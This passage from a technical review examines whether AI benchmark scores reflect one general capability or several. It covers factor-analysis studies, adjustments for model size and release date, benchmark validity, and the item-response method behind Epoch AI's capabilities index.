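The reasoning factor also depends heavily on two versions of one OpenAI model. Text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 scored 3.11 and 3.58 on it, while the next-best model scored 1.04. They account for 78% of the variance in the reasoning scores, so any test on which they were far ahead would load on this factor. That may be why a test of social bias and a test of recognising toxic comments load on it more heavily than questions from the American law school admission test do. For the bias test, the researchers instead suggest that a model has to reason to avoid the biased answer.

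Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, tested the human groupings directly. From 3,862 open models on a public leaderboard run by Hugging Face, they removed the redundant ones and analysed the remaining 591 models' scores on 12 tests. Burnell's team had used exploratory factor analysis, which derives the factors from the scores. Ilić and Gignac used confirmatory factor analysis, in which the analyst specifies in advance which tests belong together and then checks whether the scores fit that grouping. They assigned the tests to four abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory: fluid reasoning, quantitative knowledge, reading and writing, and domain knowledge.

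Kearns reports that this four-way division did not fit acceptably. The structure that did fit had a general factor, on which every test loaded, and a second factor that merged reading and writing with domain knowledge. The general factor had an average loading of 0.81 and accounted for 65.6% of the variance. The top layer of the human theory therefore applied to these models, but the layer below it mostly did not.

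### Eight factors or one?

The two exploratory studies that followed used the same method of extracting factors and reached very different counts.

Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *From Benchmarks to Skills*, tested 60 models on 44 benchmarks and found eight factors. They chose the number using Kaiser's rule and a requirement that the factors together explain 85% of the variance, then applied a varimax rotation. Two language models proposed names for the factors, and the researchers edited those names. The factors include long-document comprehension, specialist knowledge, and "precision and fidelity", which covers both a mathematics test and a summarisation test.

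The eight factors are fairly stable. When the researchers removed 30% of the models at random, the factors hardly changed, and when they extracted only six or seven factors, distinct ones merged. But a stable factor can still be small or misnamed. The highest loading of any test on "social and ethical judgment" is 0.38, so the factor accounts for only 14% of the variance even in that test. The top scorers on "graduate-level reasoning" were Claude 3.5 Haiku and Pythia-Chat-7B, a small open model. Maimon and colleagues attribute this to the two models' training on scientific material. The factor may also reflect something other than graduate-level reasoning, since a trivia quiz is among the tests that load on it.

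They also ran PCA on the same table and compared both sets of results with ratings from Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two models' answers. Across 13 models, the average of the factor scores correlated with the Arena ratings at 0.73, and the average of the component scores at 0.28. A plain average of the benchmark scores correlated more strongly than either, at 0.86.

Haznitrama and colleagues, who built the card-sorting and box-opening tests for language models, also analysed the scores of 156 models on ten standard benchmarks. They used parallel analysis to choose the number of factors and found one, which accounts for 75% of the variance. The loadings run from 0.77 for Humanity's Last Exam, which has expert-level questions, to 0.94 for GPQA Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions. Even a test of following precise instructions loads at 0.86. The researchers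 conclude that many current benchmarks measure the same thing, but they cannot tell from the loadings alone whether it is an ability or a by-product of model size and release date.

### From whole benchmarks to single questions

In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 4,000 models' answers to individual questions on six benchmarks from a later version of the Hugging Face leaderboard. They compared six possible structures. The benchmarks contain too many questions to analyse at once, so they repeatedly sampled questions from each, fitted the structures and combined the results.

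| Structure | Misfit (lower is better) | Prediction of held-out answers (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Six unrelated factors, one per benchmark | 0.09 | 0.95 |
| One general factor | 0.06 | 0.90 |
| Six factors that depend on a general one | 0.05 | 0.94 |
| Six correlated factors | 0.05 | 0.73 |
| A general factor plus six unrelated ones | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| A general factor plus six correlated ones | 0.04 | 0.77 |

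The misfit column shows how far the correlations that each structure implies are from the observed ones. The last column shows the chance that the fitted structure rates a correct answer as more likely than an incorrect one; guessing would give 0.5. The most flexible structure, in the bottom row, matches the correlations best but predicts new answers badly, which suggests that it has fitted chance patterns in the sample. Hardy and colleagues prefer the bifactor model in the row above, in which an AI model's chance of answering a question correctly depends on a general factor and a factor specific to that benchmark.

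There are seven factors because the researchers used six benchmarks, so the number itself is not a discovery. They also found that flexible structures could still fit well after they randomly shuffled the questions among the benchmarks, so the benchmark labels explain only part of what the questions have in common beyond the general factor.

Analyzing individual questions can yield more factors than analyzing benchmark totals, even when the models and tests are the same. Suppose that each of the three tests in the first example has ten questions. Questions from the same test correlate at 0.5, and questions from different tests at 0.385. The totals on the three tests then correlate at 0.7, as before, and give one factor. But an analysis of the 30 separate questions gives two eigenvalues of 1.65 and 27 of 0.5 after the largest, 13.2, so Kaiser's rule gives three factors.

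Scores on individual questions can reveal factors that whole-test scores hide, because questions on the same test share features such as a format, a scoring rule and often a subject. These features show up as a factor when each question contributes a score, but if each test contributes only one, their effect is left in the part of the score that factors common to several tests don't explain. A factor found this way may not be a capability, since skill with one benchmark's answer format would produce the same pattern.

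The same thing happens with parts of a benchmark. Hardy and colleagues analyze six benchmarks and find a single factor specific to one of them, BIG-Bench Hard, while Kearns finds five factors within BIG-Bench Hard alone.

### Why the counts differ

| Study | Models | Scores analysed | How the number was chosen | Factors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 tasks | Hull method | 3 |
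| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 tests | Proposed in advance, then revised | General factor plus 1 |
| Maimon and colleagues | 60 | 44 benchmarks | Kaiser's rule and 85% of variance | 8 |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 benchmarks | Parallel analysis | 1 |
| Hardy and colleagues | Over 4,000 | Questions from 6 benchmarks | Comparison of six structures | General factor plus 6 |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 parts of 1 benchmark | Parallel analysis | 5 |

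The choice of tests limits how many factors an analysis can find. Ten tests give too few correlations to identify eight factors, so Haznitrama's team could not have reproduced Maimon's result whatever rule they used. Their ten benchmarks are also all demanding problem sets in text. One of the team's own tests, Raven's matrices in picture form, had a correlation of only 0.09 with the average of standard benchmarks. That figure comes from ten models, but it suggests that a few visual puzzles could have added a second factor.

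The sample of models matters just as much. In the 2023 study, models trained to follow instructions tended to do better on the reasoning factor and worse at predicting the next word of ordinary text. This contrast helped separate the two factors, and it would probably have been weaker if every model in the sample had been trained this way. Factors can also go out of date. When Maimon and colleagues fitted their factors to 48 older models and used them to reconstruct the scores of newer ones, the errors were three to four times as large as for the older models.

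Large samples are also a problem, because many entries on the Hugging Face leaderboard are lightly modified copies of a few base models. Hardy and colleagues warn that these copies make results look more precise than they are and bias them towards the most-copied families. The copies also undermine parallel analysis, because its random tables are generated as if every copy were an independent model, which makes the threshold for counting a factor too low. Ilić and Gignac dropped about 85% of the entries they started with, but Kearns kept every model with complete results, so some of Kearns's smaller factors may reflect differences between families of copies.

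Burnell and colleagues noted in 2023 that their result could reflect the narrow range of the tests, since HELM's designers had meant to test a wide variety of abilities but their tasks seemed to measure only three. The single factor found across ten benchmarks could be read the same way. It gives someone drawing up an inventory a better reason to add different kinds of test than to cut the list to one entry.

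## What does the general factor measure?

Models that score higher than others on one test usually score higher on other tests too. A general factor summarises this pattern but does not explain it. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* offers two explanations and a clue from a principal component analysis of benchmarks created since 2023.

The first component accounts for about half of the variance, and its weights are all positive, so it rises with a model's score on any of the benchmarks. The second is much smaller and only borderline significant in a parallel analysis. It rises with scores on tests of computer use and office work, and falls with scores on video questions and FrontierMath Tier 4. The author couldn't name it at first, but a colleague said "it's Claude". The five highest-scoring models on it are all Anthropic's Claude models, and the five lowest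 are all OpenAI's.

The first component has two possible explanations. In what the author calls the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs how well a model does on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who raises it improves everything at once. In the "contingent" world, models have many unrelated abilities, and each takes separate work to improve. Scores still rise together because customers want models that can do everything, so developers do all of that work. The difference matters for the future because in the contingent world, developers will have to keep working on each kind of task separately, and progress on one will do little for the others.

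### What would tell the two worlds apart?

Benchmark scores look much the same in both cases. Suppose developers improve three unrelated skills every year, and release date accounts for 70% of the variance in each. Any two of the skills will then correlate at 0.7, as in the three-test example above, which seemed to show a single factor.

Psychologists have had this argument about people for over a century. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, separates "psychometric g", which is just the first component of a set of test scores, from "psychological g", a single mental capacity that makes the scores correlate. Someone can accept the first and deny the second. Godfrey Thomson, for instance, argued in 1916 that tests correlate because each draws on many small abilities and any two tests share some of them.

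Researchers could train copies of one AI model on extra material in a single area and then test the copies on everything else, an experiment that would be impossible with people. Widespread gains would favour the deep world over the contingent one, in which gains should stay within the trained area.

Epoch suggests an easier test, which is to find an unusual benchmark that no model has trained on and see whether the generally strong models also do well on it. But outsiders don't know what is in the training data, so they can't tell which benchmarks are unusual for a model. Benchmarks on which the top models do badly also tend to attract attention, which biases the choice of benchmark.

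A low score alone doesn't show whether a skill goes along with general ability. Correlations depend on how models compare with one another, so a skill can correlate with general ability even if every model is poor at it. GPT-6 Astra, for example, does badly at counting objects in pictures, but it still did better than the seven other models in the same comparison.

The author treats the Claude component as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic concentrated on coding agents and its models did not also become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a result. Heavy spending on specialised training data is stronger evidence, but developers might also buy such data in the deep world if practice at one industry's tasks helps with others.

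Unequal practice can also hide an ability that models share. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) found that models ranked considerably differently on GSM8K and MathQA, two sets of mathematics problems. After every model was trained on each benchmark with the same kind of reinforcement learning, the rankings agreed much better. So some of what looks like specialised skill is familiarity with a particular test. Both tests are mathematical, so the result doesn't show whether a common ability extends to unrelated tasks.

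### Removing the effect of model size

Some of the general factor may come from comparing small, old models with large, new ones. In Epoch AI's collection of benchmarks, the median rank correlation between two benchmarks is 0.73. It is 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as coding, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. Epoch warns that a wide range of release dates inflates such correlations. One benchmark in the collection has results for models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and almost any test would rank those two in the same order.

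Kearns removed the effect of size from the BIG-Bench Hard scores described above. A model's size is its number of parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. For each of the 19 tasks, Kearns fitted a scaling law, which is a curve that predicts a model's score from its size:

expected score = c + (1 − c) / (1 + e^(−a(log n − b)))

This is the capability formula from the start of the report, with the logarithm of the number of parameters, n, in place of θ. The constant c is the score a model would get by guessing, such as 0.5 on a true-or-false task. Kearns then subtracted the expected score from the actual one. If the curve predicts 62% for a model that scores 70%, the model's residual is +8 points. Correlating the residuals shows whether models that do well for their size on one task also do well for their size on others.

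The mean correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48, and the first eigenvalue fell from 11.7 to 9.3 out of 19. A few pairs of tasks became slightly negatively correlated, but most of the correlation between tasks remained.

Kearns nevertheless concludes that the general factor is an illusory proxy for size. Size accounted for 47% of the variation in the dominant factor, which accounted for 72% of the shared variance. Kearns's preferred model changes the ordinary factor analysis by adding size as an influence on the factors and relating the factors to scores by a curve instead of a straight line. In that model, two large factors, with 41% and 36% of the shared variance, replace the dominant one.

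But the thesis also includes a version with the curve and without size, in which the two largest factors account for 41% and 37%. The curve alone broke up the dominant factor, so the break-up is not evidence that the factor was really size.

Kearns's prediction experiment also counts against that conclusion. Kearns held out one task at a time, fitted each predictor to the 80% of models with the lowest scores on that task, and predicted the scores of the top 20%. Predictions from size alone had an average squared error of 3.56, compared with 1.47 for predictions from the principal components of the other tasks and 1.16 for predictions from Kearns's model. The difference between the last two is not statistically significant, and a single task accounts for about 70% of it. But predictions from size alone were the worst on all 19 tasks, so a model's other scores contain a good deal of information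 that its size does not.

### Removing the effect of release date

Most developers of leading models keep the models' sizes secret, so *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) adjusted for release date instead of size. It used scores from Artificial Analysis's public leaderboard as of 6 July 2026. The main analysis covers 96 configurations with scores on all 12 chosen benchmarks. A configuration is a model at one setting, such as high or low reasoning effort, so the same model can appear more than once.

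Four of the benchmarks are "economic", meaning they imitate paid work. In GDPval, judges compare pieces of professional work. Terminal-Bench tests command-line tasks, τ³-Banking tests multi-step banking procedures, and τ²-Bench tests conversations in which the model has to use tools to help a simulated user. The other eight cover academic knowledge, scientific coding, long documents and following instructions.

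Zhu set the hypotheses and pass marks in advance, but file records show that Zhu saved the plan only 59 minutes before capturing the data. Zhu did not deposit the plan publicly until later.

| Hypothesis | Result | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| The first factor has over 50% of the common variance | 74.5% | Yes |
| Release date accounts for at least 30% of the variation in that factor | 50.5% | Yes |
| Adjusting for date lowers the factor's share by at least 15 points | 14.9 points | No |
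| The economic benchmarks form a factor of their own | Only one factor retained | No |
| Several factors predict economic scores better than one index | Squared error lower by 0.037 | Yes |

To adjust for date, Zhu fitted a straight line to each benchmark's scores over time and repeated the factor analysis on the deviations from the line. The first factor's share of the common variance fell from 74.5% to 59.6%.

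The near miss at 15 points means very little. The 95% interval for the drop runs from −5.3 to +32.7 points, so the data are compatible with no drop or a very large one. Zhu chose the pass mark after misreading Kearns's fall from 72% to 41% as the effect of adjusting for size. The plan had also called for one row per model. With the data arranged that way, the drop across 89 models is 24.1 points, which would have passed. Zhu kept the pass mark and reported a failure.

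Another weakness of the two shares is that they come from a three-factor analysis, although parallel analysis, Kaiser's rule and the scree plot all supported only one factor. Zhu had to extract more because a single factor accounts for 100% of the common variance by definition.

The correlation between tests, a simpler measure, gives a similar impression in Krakauer's data on 19 models and five benchmarks. When Krakauer removed a straight-line trend over time, the mean correlation fell from 0.82 to 0.71, but all ten pairs of benchmarks remained positively correlated, so models that were above the trend on one benchmark tended to be above it on others.

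The general factor partly reflects models getting bigger and newer. The rest need not be a single ability. A company with more money, better data and more skilled staff than its rivals could improve many unrelated abilities at once, and its models would then do better than others of similar size and date on all of them. Adjusting for date can also remove too much, because it takes out real gains in capability along with everything else that changed over time.

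### Is skill at paid work a separate ability?

Zhu's last two results seem to conflict, but they come from different tests of validity. The structural test, which uses the correlations between benchmark scores, shows that the economic benchmarks form no factor of their own. The predictive test, which measures how accurately one can forecast scores left out of the analysis, shows that several factors predict economic benchmark scores better than one index does.

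Zhu used parallel analysis for the structural test. With only 96 configurations, a second factor would have needed an eigenvalue above 1.57, but its eigenvalue was 0.91 before adjusting for date. There was still only one factor after the adjustment.

In the predictive test, Zhu removed one benchmark and predicted its scores from the other 11. Zhu used four-fifths of the configurations to extract the factors and fit the prediction, and the remaining fifth to check it. One method used the average of the 11 scores and another used three factors. The average accounted for 77% of the variance in economic scores, and the factors accounted for 81%.

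A made-up example shows how both results can be true. Suppose four of 12 tests involve paid work and correlate with one another at 0.85, while all other pairs correlate at 0.75. The work tests have something extra in common, but the second eigenvalue is only 0.45, so a structural test on 96 models would almost certainly miss this extra overlap.

The average of the other 11 tests accounts for 77.7% of the variance in a work test's scores. Two averages, one for the other three work tests and one for the eight remaining tests, can account for 81.4% if each gets the best weight. That is about the gain that Zhu found. The extra skill is too small to stand out as a factor in a sample of this size, but large enough to improve a forecast.

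The 12 benchmarks seem to measure more than one index can capture, but Zhu's data don't support the idea that the missing part is a skill specific to paid work, as it is in the example. The three factors also improved predictions of the other eight benchmarks, and by slightly more on average (0.048, against 0.037 for the four economic benchmarks). Zhu also kept the other three economic benchmarks in the data when predicting each one, and did not run the stricter test of removing all four together.

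When Zhu extracted three factors anyway and adjusted for date, all four economic benchmarks loaded mainly on the same factor. But a harder set of command-line tasks, which Zhu had classed as scientific coding, and a general knowledge test that penalises invented answers also loaded mainly on it. The knowledge test had a loading of 0.69, higher than two of the economic benchmarks.

The predictive result also depends on the method. The figures above come from ridge regression, which predicts with a weighted sum of its inputs and keeps the weights small. Zhu also tried random forests and gradient boosting, which are both based on decision trees. With these methods, the three factors did worse than the average, and the squared error rose by 0.23 and 0.18.

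A decision tree sorts models into groups by a series of cut-offs, such as whether the first factor is above 0.5, and predicts the average score of each group. The single index is already a sum of scores, so a tree only has to cut it into enough steps. With three factors, the tree needs many cuts to approximate a weighted sum, which soon leaves few of the roughly 77 configurations in each group. This is probably why the result reversed. The tree methods were less accurate than ridge regression even with the single index, so their failure is weak evidence about whether the extra factors contain information. Still, the test would have been cleaner if the plan had specified a method.

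*You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) supports the idea of a small second dimension. It found that two dimensions captured the dominant variation in a public 84-by-133 table of scores, and used them to fill in missing results. The method is unreliable for models whose pattern of strengths is unlike any other in the table, and those are often the models people would most want to test.

### Does general ability suppress specialised ability?

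Krakauer makes the bolder claim that AI models exhibit "general intelligence suppressing specialized intelligences". The evidence comes from the five benchmarks mentioned above: MMLU (general knowledge), GSM8K (school arithmetic), MATH (competition mathematics), HumanEval (programming) and GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science). Krakauer removed the first principal component and correlated what was left. Seven of the ten correlations were negative, with a mean of −0.24. Krakauer reads these as trade-offs, in which a model gains in one skill at the expense of another.

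The negative correlations come mostly from the arithmetic. The five benchmarks have almost equal weights in the first component, so removing it is nearly the same as subtracting each model's own average from its five scores. The remainders then have to add up to zero, so a model that is above its average on one test must be below it on at least one other, whether or not the skills compete.

If the five remainders always sum to zero, the variance of their sum is also zero. That variance is the sum of five variances and 20 covariances, because each of the ten pairs counts twice. If every remainder has variance v and the average covariance is k, then 5v + 20k = 0, so the average correlation, k/v, is −1/4. Krakauer's −0.24 is what one would expect if five tests shared a general factor and otherwise differed only by luck.

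The same goes for the finding that trade-offs persist over time. Krakauer found that the correlations for four of the six benchmark pairs had the same sign in two successive periods. But all four were negative, and with four benchmarks the arithmetic pushes the average correlation down to −1/3.

Two pairs of tests were exceptions, with correlations far above −0.25 after the adjustment. MATH and GPQA correlated at +0.59, and GSM8K and HumanEval at +0.53. Krakauer takes this as a sign of two groups, reasoning and execution. But GSM8K and HumanEval may just be easier. Strong models get close to full marks on both while their scores on MATH and GPQA are still climbing, and this alone would make results on the two easier tests resemble each other. It is hard to tell with only 19 models, and Krakauer's own parallel analysis keeps only one component.

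Models that are unusually good at one skill for their release date tend to be unusually good at others too. After removing the time trend, even the weakest correlation, between GSM8K and GPQA, is +0.47. If skills competed, we would expect some of these correlations to be negative. Developers may well face trade-offs when they divide a fixed training budget, but showing that would require training the same model on different mixtures of data.

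Krakauer also argues that the general factor has been weakening since early 2024, as developers began to specialise. On four of the benchmarks, the first component's share of the variance fell from 92% to 80% and then to 64%, in groups of eight, seven and four models. Krakauer acknowledges that the last group is too small to test. In Zhu's much larger sample from 2026, which uses different benchmarks, the first component still explains 79% of the variance.

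### Do the tests measure what their names suggest?

A general factor can only reflect what its tests measure, and a test's name is an unreliable guide to that. For *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks of capability and safety and analysed the 48 that gave usable rankings. They checked whether benchmarks of the same concept agreed with each other (convergent validity) and agreed less with benchmarks of other concepts (discriminant validity), as psychologists expect of good tests.

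Capability benchmarks meant to measure the same ability agreed with one another, but they mostly failed to distinguish one ability from another. Tests of reasoning agreed with tests of knowledge about as well as they agreed with one another, which is what a strong general factor would produce. Safety benchmarks meant to measure the same thing agreed less consistently. Tests of bias often disagreed, for example, perhaps because "bias" covers several different things.

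Some safety tests seem to measure capability. In one item from BBQ, a test of social bias, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to answer who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A biased model might choose John, but so might a model that reasons badly. BBQ accuracy correlated more with scores on reasoning tests than with scores on other bias tests, so a rising score may only show that models are getting better at reading. This is a practical problem because BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that companies report for a new model, according to Desai and colleagues.

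Some tests don't fit the general pattern. Models that refuse more harmful requests tend to refuse more harmless ones too, so they do better on tests of refusal and worse on tests of excessive caution. A list made up only of capability benchmarks would leave out such tests, so its general factor would look more general than it is.

When Desai and colleagues predicted how closely two benchmarks agreed, a shared scoring format counted about twice as much as a shared concept. A factor from a set of multiple-choice tests may therefore partly reflect skill at answering multiple-choice questions.

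Designers could catch more of these problems before publishing. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 articles that introduced benchmarks at leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Only 53.4% of the articles gave evidence that the benchmark measured what it claimed to, and the reviewers counted fairly modest evidence, such as an argument that the design reflected what users want. Most articles (78.2%) defined the ability in question, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested. Only 16.0% of the articles used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare models.

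The review leaves out benchmarks that companies published without peer review, and two reviewers of the same article agreed only moderately, so the exact percentages are uncertain. But the faults are easy to recognise in particular tests. Bean and colleagues point out that a benchmark made from a no-calculator mathematics exam will contain numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic simple. A high score on it does not show that a model can handle larger numbers.

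Their eight recommendations include defining the ability precisely, testing for skills that might distort the result, and studying models' mistakes. They apply these to GSM8K, whose word problems require reading, logic and arithmetic. They judge it generally valid as a test of school mathematics, but would want to know how much each skill contributes before calling it a test of reasoning. They also note that models did much worse on newly written questions of the same kind, which suggests that some had seen the originals in training.

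## How are different benchmarks joined into one scale?

Comparing models by their average score, or by a factor, works only if the models took the same tests, and models released years apart seldom have. Most benchmarks saturate within months or a few years, meaning that the best models all score close to the maximum, and evaluators move on to harder ones. The harder benchmarks can't distinguish between old models. GPT-2 was much better than the first GPT, for example, but both would get 0% on FrontierMath.

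Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, proposed joining benchmarks into one scale by adapting a method that exam boards use to compare students who sat different exams. The team came from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, and Google DeepMind funded the work.

### Item response theory

Item response theory is a family of statistical models that explain each answer on a test by the ability of the test-taker and the difficulty of the question. Analysts estimate both at once from the answers. A student who gets half of a hard paper right can then come out ahead of one who gets most of an easy paper right. The capability formula with θ and b belongs to this family, and Ho and colleagues use the same formula with a whole benchmark in place of a single question:

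expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

The model's capability C replaces θ, the benchmark's difficulty D replaces b, and the benchmark's slope α replaces a, so a model whose capability equals the difficulty should again score 50%. With a slope of 1, a model of capability 2 should score about 73% on a benchmark of difficulty 1 and about 27% on one of difficulty 3. With a slope of 3, it would score 95% and 5%. A steep slope means the questions are about equally hard, so models go from failing most of them to passing most of them over a small range of capability.

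Many benchmarks have published totals but no results for individual questions, so using totals let the team include far more tests. But it also means that if someone split a benchmark into two halves of equal difficulty and entered them separately, the benchmark would count for about twice as much without adding any new information.

### How one model links two tests

Suppose three models have taken two tests, both with a slope of 1:

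| Model | Old test | New test |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 50% | Not taken |
| Middle | 88% | 27% |
| Late | Not taken | 73% |

If we set the old test's difficulty at 0, Early is at 0 and Middle, with 88%, is at 2. Middle scored 27% on the new test, so Middle is one unit below that test, whose difficulty is therefore 3. Late is one unit above the new test, at 4. Early and Late have no test in common, but we can now place them four units apart and predict that Late would get 98% on the old test and Early 5% on the new one.

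Middle is the only model that took both tests, and one shared model isn't enough to determine the new test's slope. Suppose another model takes both and gets 73% on the old test, which puts it at 1. If the new test's slope is 1, the model should get 12% there. If it gets 5% instead, the slope must be 2, the new test's difficulty is 2.5, and Late drops from 4 to 3. So a mistake about the slope changes the estimated distances between models.

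A computer searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that together best fit the known scores. Many sets of values fit equally well. Adding 100 to every capability and difficulty leaves C − D, and therefore every predicted score, unchanged. Doubling all the capabilities and difficulties and halving all the slopes also leaves the predicted scores unchanged. Because the scores can't determine the scale's zero or the size of its unit, Ho and colleagues set both by giving WinoGrande, a 2019 test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1.

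### How well does it fit?

Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which covers about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They left out models with results on three or fewer benchmarks. The fitted formula accounted for about 86% of the variance in the scores, with a typical error of around ten percentage points. They think they overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because hardly any model had done well on them yet, and it is hard to tell from scores near zero how far away the 50% mark is.

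GPT-4 scored 1.60, GPT-4.5 scored 2.09 and GPT-5 scored 2.65. Among models that set a record when they were released, capability rose by 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67), which is about the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. The choice of benchmarks made little difference to this rate, as the median was 0.54 across 100 runs that each dropped benchmarks at random. Including the few models from before 2023 had a larger effect, lowering the rate to 0.42.

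They also searched for an acceleration by fitting two straight lines that meet at the date that best fits the data. The lines met in April 2024, when the rate rose from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year, a factor of 1.95. This was just short of the factor of 2 that the team had required. In simulations, the method usually detected a real doubling of the rate within two or three months, but it also falsely detected an acceleration in 38% of the simulations that had none. The researchers recommend the method as a prompt for further investigation.

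As an outside check, the researchers compared their capability estimates with time horizons published by METR. A model's time horizon is the length of software task, measured in human working time, that it fails half the time. They fitted a straight line between capability and the logarithm of the time horizon on about 60% of the shared models and tested it on the rest. Capability accounted for 85% of the variation. Scores on GPQA Diamond alone accounted for 75%, and the median for the 18 benchmarks with enough data was 62%. FrontierMath reached 97%, but with only about ten models. On the fitted line, each 0.19-unit increase in capability corresponds to a doubling of the time horizon.

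This is decent evidence that combining benchmarks gives a better measure than picking one. It doesn't show that the combined measure works for every kind of task, since METR's tasks are also mostly about software.

Some benchmarks fit the common scale badly. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests coding, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than its capability predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which uses images, several Claude models did worse than predicted and Gemini models did better. Ho and colleagues take this as weak evidence that Anthropic concentrated on code and Google DeepMind on images.

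Developers may also train for the benchmarks they advertise. To test this, the team estimated capabilities separately from benchmarks that leading developers had reported and from benchmarks that none of them had. Estimates from the reported benchmarks were 0.12 units higher, equal to two or three months of progress, but random divisions of the benchmarks often produced differences that large.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

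Epoch AI uses the method in its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which it updates as new results come in. It sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. GPT-5's score changes from 2.65 to 150 only because the scale is different, as when a temperature is converted from Celsius to Fahrenheit.

Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists 59 benchmarks and counts 264 models. Epoch runs 13 of the benchmarks itself, takes results for 32 from other groups' leaderboards, and relies on developers' own reports for 14 older ones such as GSM8K. Developers may report only flattering results, which is one reason to include the other two kinds. METR's time horizons are now among the inputs, so agreement between Epoch's scale and those horizons is no longer the independent check it was in the paper.

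Before fitting, Epoch adjusts the scores so that random guessing counts as zero. On a test with four options per question, 25% becomes 0% and 62.5% becomes 50%. Epoch also corrects for known errors in benchmarks. The first version of FrontierMath had an error rate of 43% in its three easier tiers, so 57% counts as full marks there. If a model has results at several settings, Epoch uses the best one for each benchmark. The index therefore describes the upper end of what a model can do, and the same model may do much worse at a cheaper setting.

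Epoch AI leaves out models from before 2023, for which it has few results. According to its *Methodology*, a model also needs at least four adjusted scores between 10% and 90% to be included. Scores outside that range are poor estimates of capability, because models with very different capabilities would score nearly the same.

In November 2026, Epoch changed how it estimates the index. The old method looked for the single best set of values, while the new Bayesian method produces a range of plausible values for each model. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) explains that this gives better-justified uncertainty estimates and allows direct comparisons between models. For example, *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) gives GPT-6 Astra a 72% probability of being more capable than Claude Opus 5.5 and a 99% probability of being more capable than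 Claude Fable 5.1. The change moved scores by only about one point on average for models stronger than GPT-4.

The new method can't handle a score of exactly 100%, so Epoch replaces it with 99.9%. Tim H (2026), in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, objects that the results depend on this choice. On a benchmark with a slope of 0.21, a score of 99% would put a model 22 points above the benchmark's difficulty, and 99.9% would put it 33 points above. The model's other scores will limit the effect, but a perfect score gives no reason to prefer one replacement over the other.

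Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November 2026, ahead of Astra's 169. Astra had first scored 166, but Epoch fits all the models and benchmarks together, so a model's score can change when results for other models arrive. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* also gives indices for single subjects on the same scale. When Astra's general score was 166, it scored 170 in mathematics and 164 in software engineering, where Fable 5.1 scored 167. The general index, on which Astra led Fable 5.1 by two points, would have misled anyone choosing a model to write code.

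The score also depends on who runs the method. According to online notes titled *Epoch AI*, Anthropic has its own version with hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks, and its scores are not comparable with the public ones.

### Does "ten points better" have a fixed meaning?

A scale has equal intervals if a given difference means the same amount everywhere on it. On the Celsius scale, for example, going from 10 to 20 degrees is the same increase in temperature as going from 80 to 90. Epoch AI describes the ECI as linear in this sense, so in theory a rise from 100 to 110 should be as "impressive" as one from 140 to 150. The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that neither the ECI nor any other measure of AI capability has equal intervals.

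Within the formula, ten points do mean something definite for any one benchmark. They multiply the odds of success by a fixed factor. But the factor varies with the slope. Epoch gives the example of ARC-AGI and WeirdML, a machine learning test, which have the same difficulty (145.4) and slopes of 0.21 and 0.08:

| | WeirdML | ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
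| Factor by which ten points multiply the odds | 2.2 | 8.2 |

If every benchmark had the same slope, ten points would multiply the odds of a correct answer by the same factor on all of them. Psychologists call this special case the Rasch model. The essay accepts that it would give a real scale of equal intervals, but only for those odds. Someone who gets six out of ten on a maths test isn't 50% better at maths than someone who gets four.

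The choice of curve is another problem. On the logistic curve, going from 88% to 98% on a benchmark takes nearly five times as much extra capability as going from 50% to 60%. Ho and colleagues also tried a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%, on which the two improvements are equal. The straight line accounted for 86.8% of the variance and the logistic curve for 86.4%, which is almost no reason to prefer either. If analysts assume only that each benchmark's curve rises with capability, the scores determine the order of the models but not the distances between them.

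The essay grants that a different curve would change the details but not the broad picture. The ECI correlates at about 0.97 with the models' rank order, so a graph of ranks over time would look much the same. But ranks don't have equal intervals. If a company released 100 small upgrades instead of one big one, the top rank would rise sharply. A graph can therefore look smooth and sensible without its units being equal.

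School testing has the same problem. When testers join exams for different ages into one scale to measure how much children learn, the gaps between children appear to grow or shrink with age depending on the statistical method. The testers have little basis for choosing between methods.

People's impressions don't settle the question for AI either. When Ho and colleagues included older models, GPT-3 scored 1.01, GPT-4 1.62 and GPT-5 2.61, so the second jump was more than one and a half times the first, though many people had found it less impressive. The researchers suggest that the many releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5 made progress feel gradual, or that the estimates for the oldest models are unreliable. According to the essay, the sizes of the jumps come from the modelling assumptions, so there was no reason to expect them to match people's impressions.

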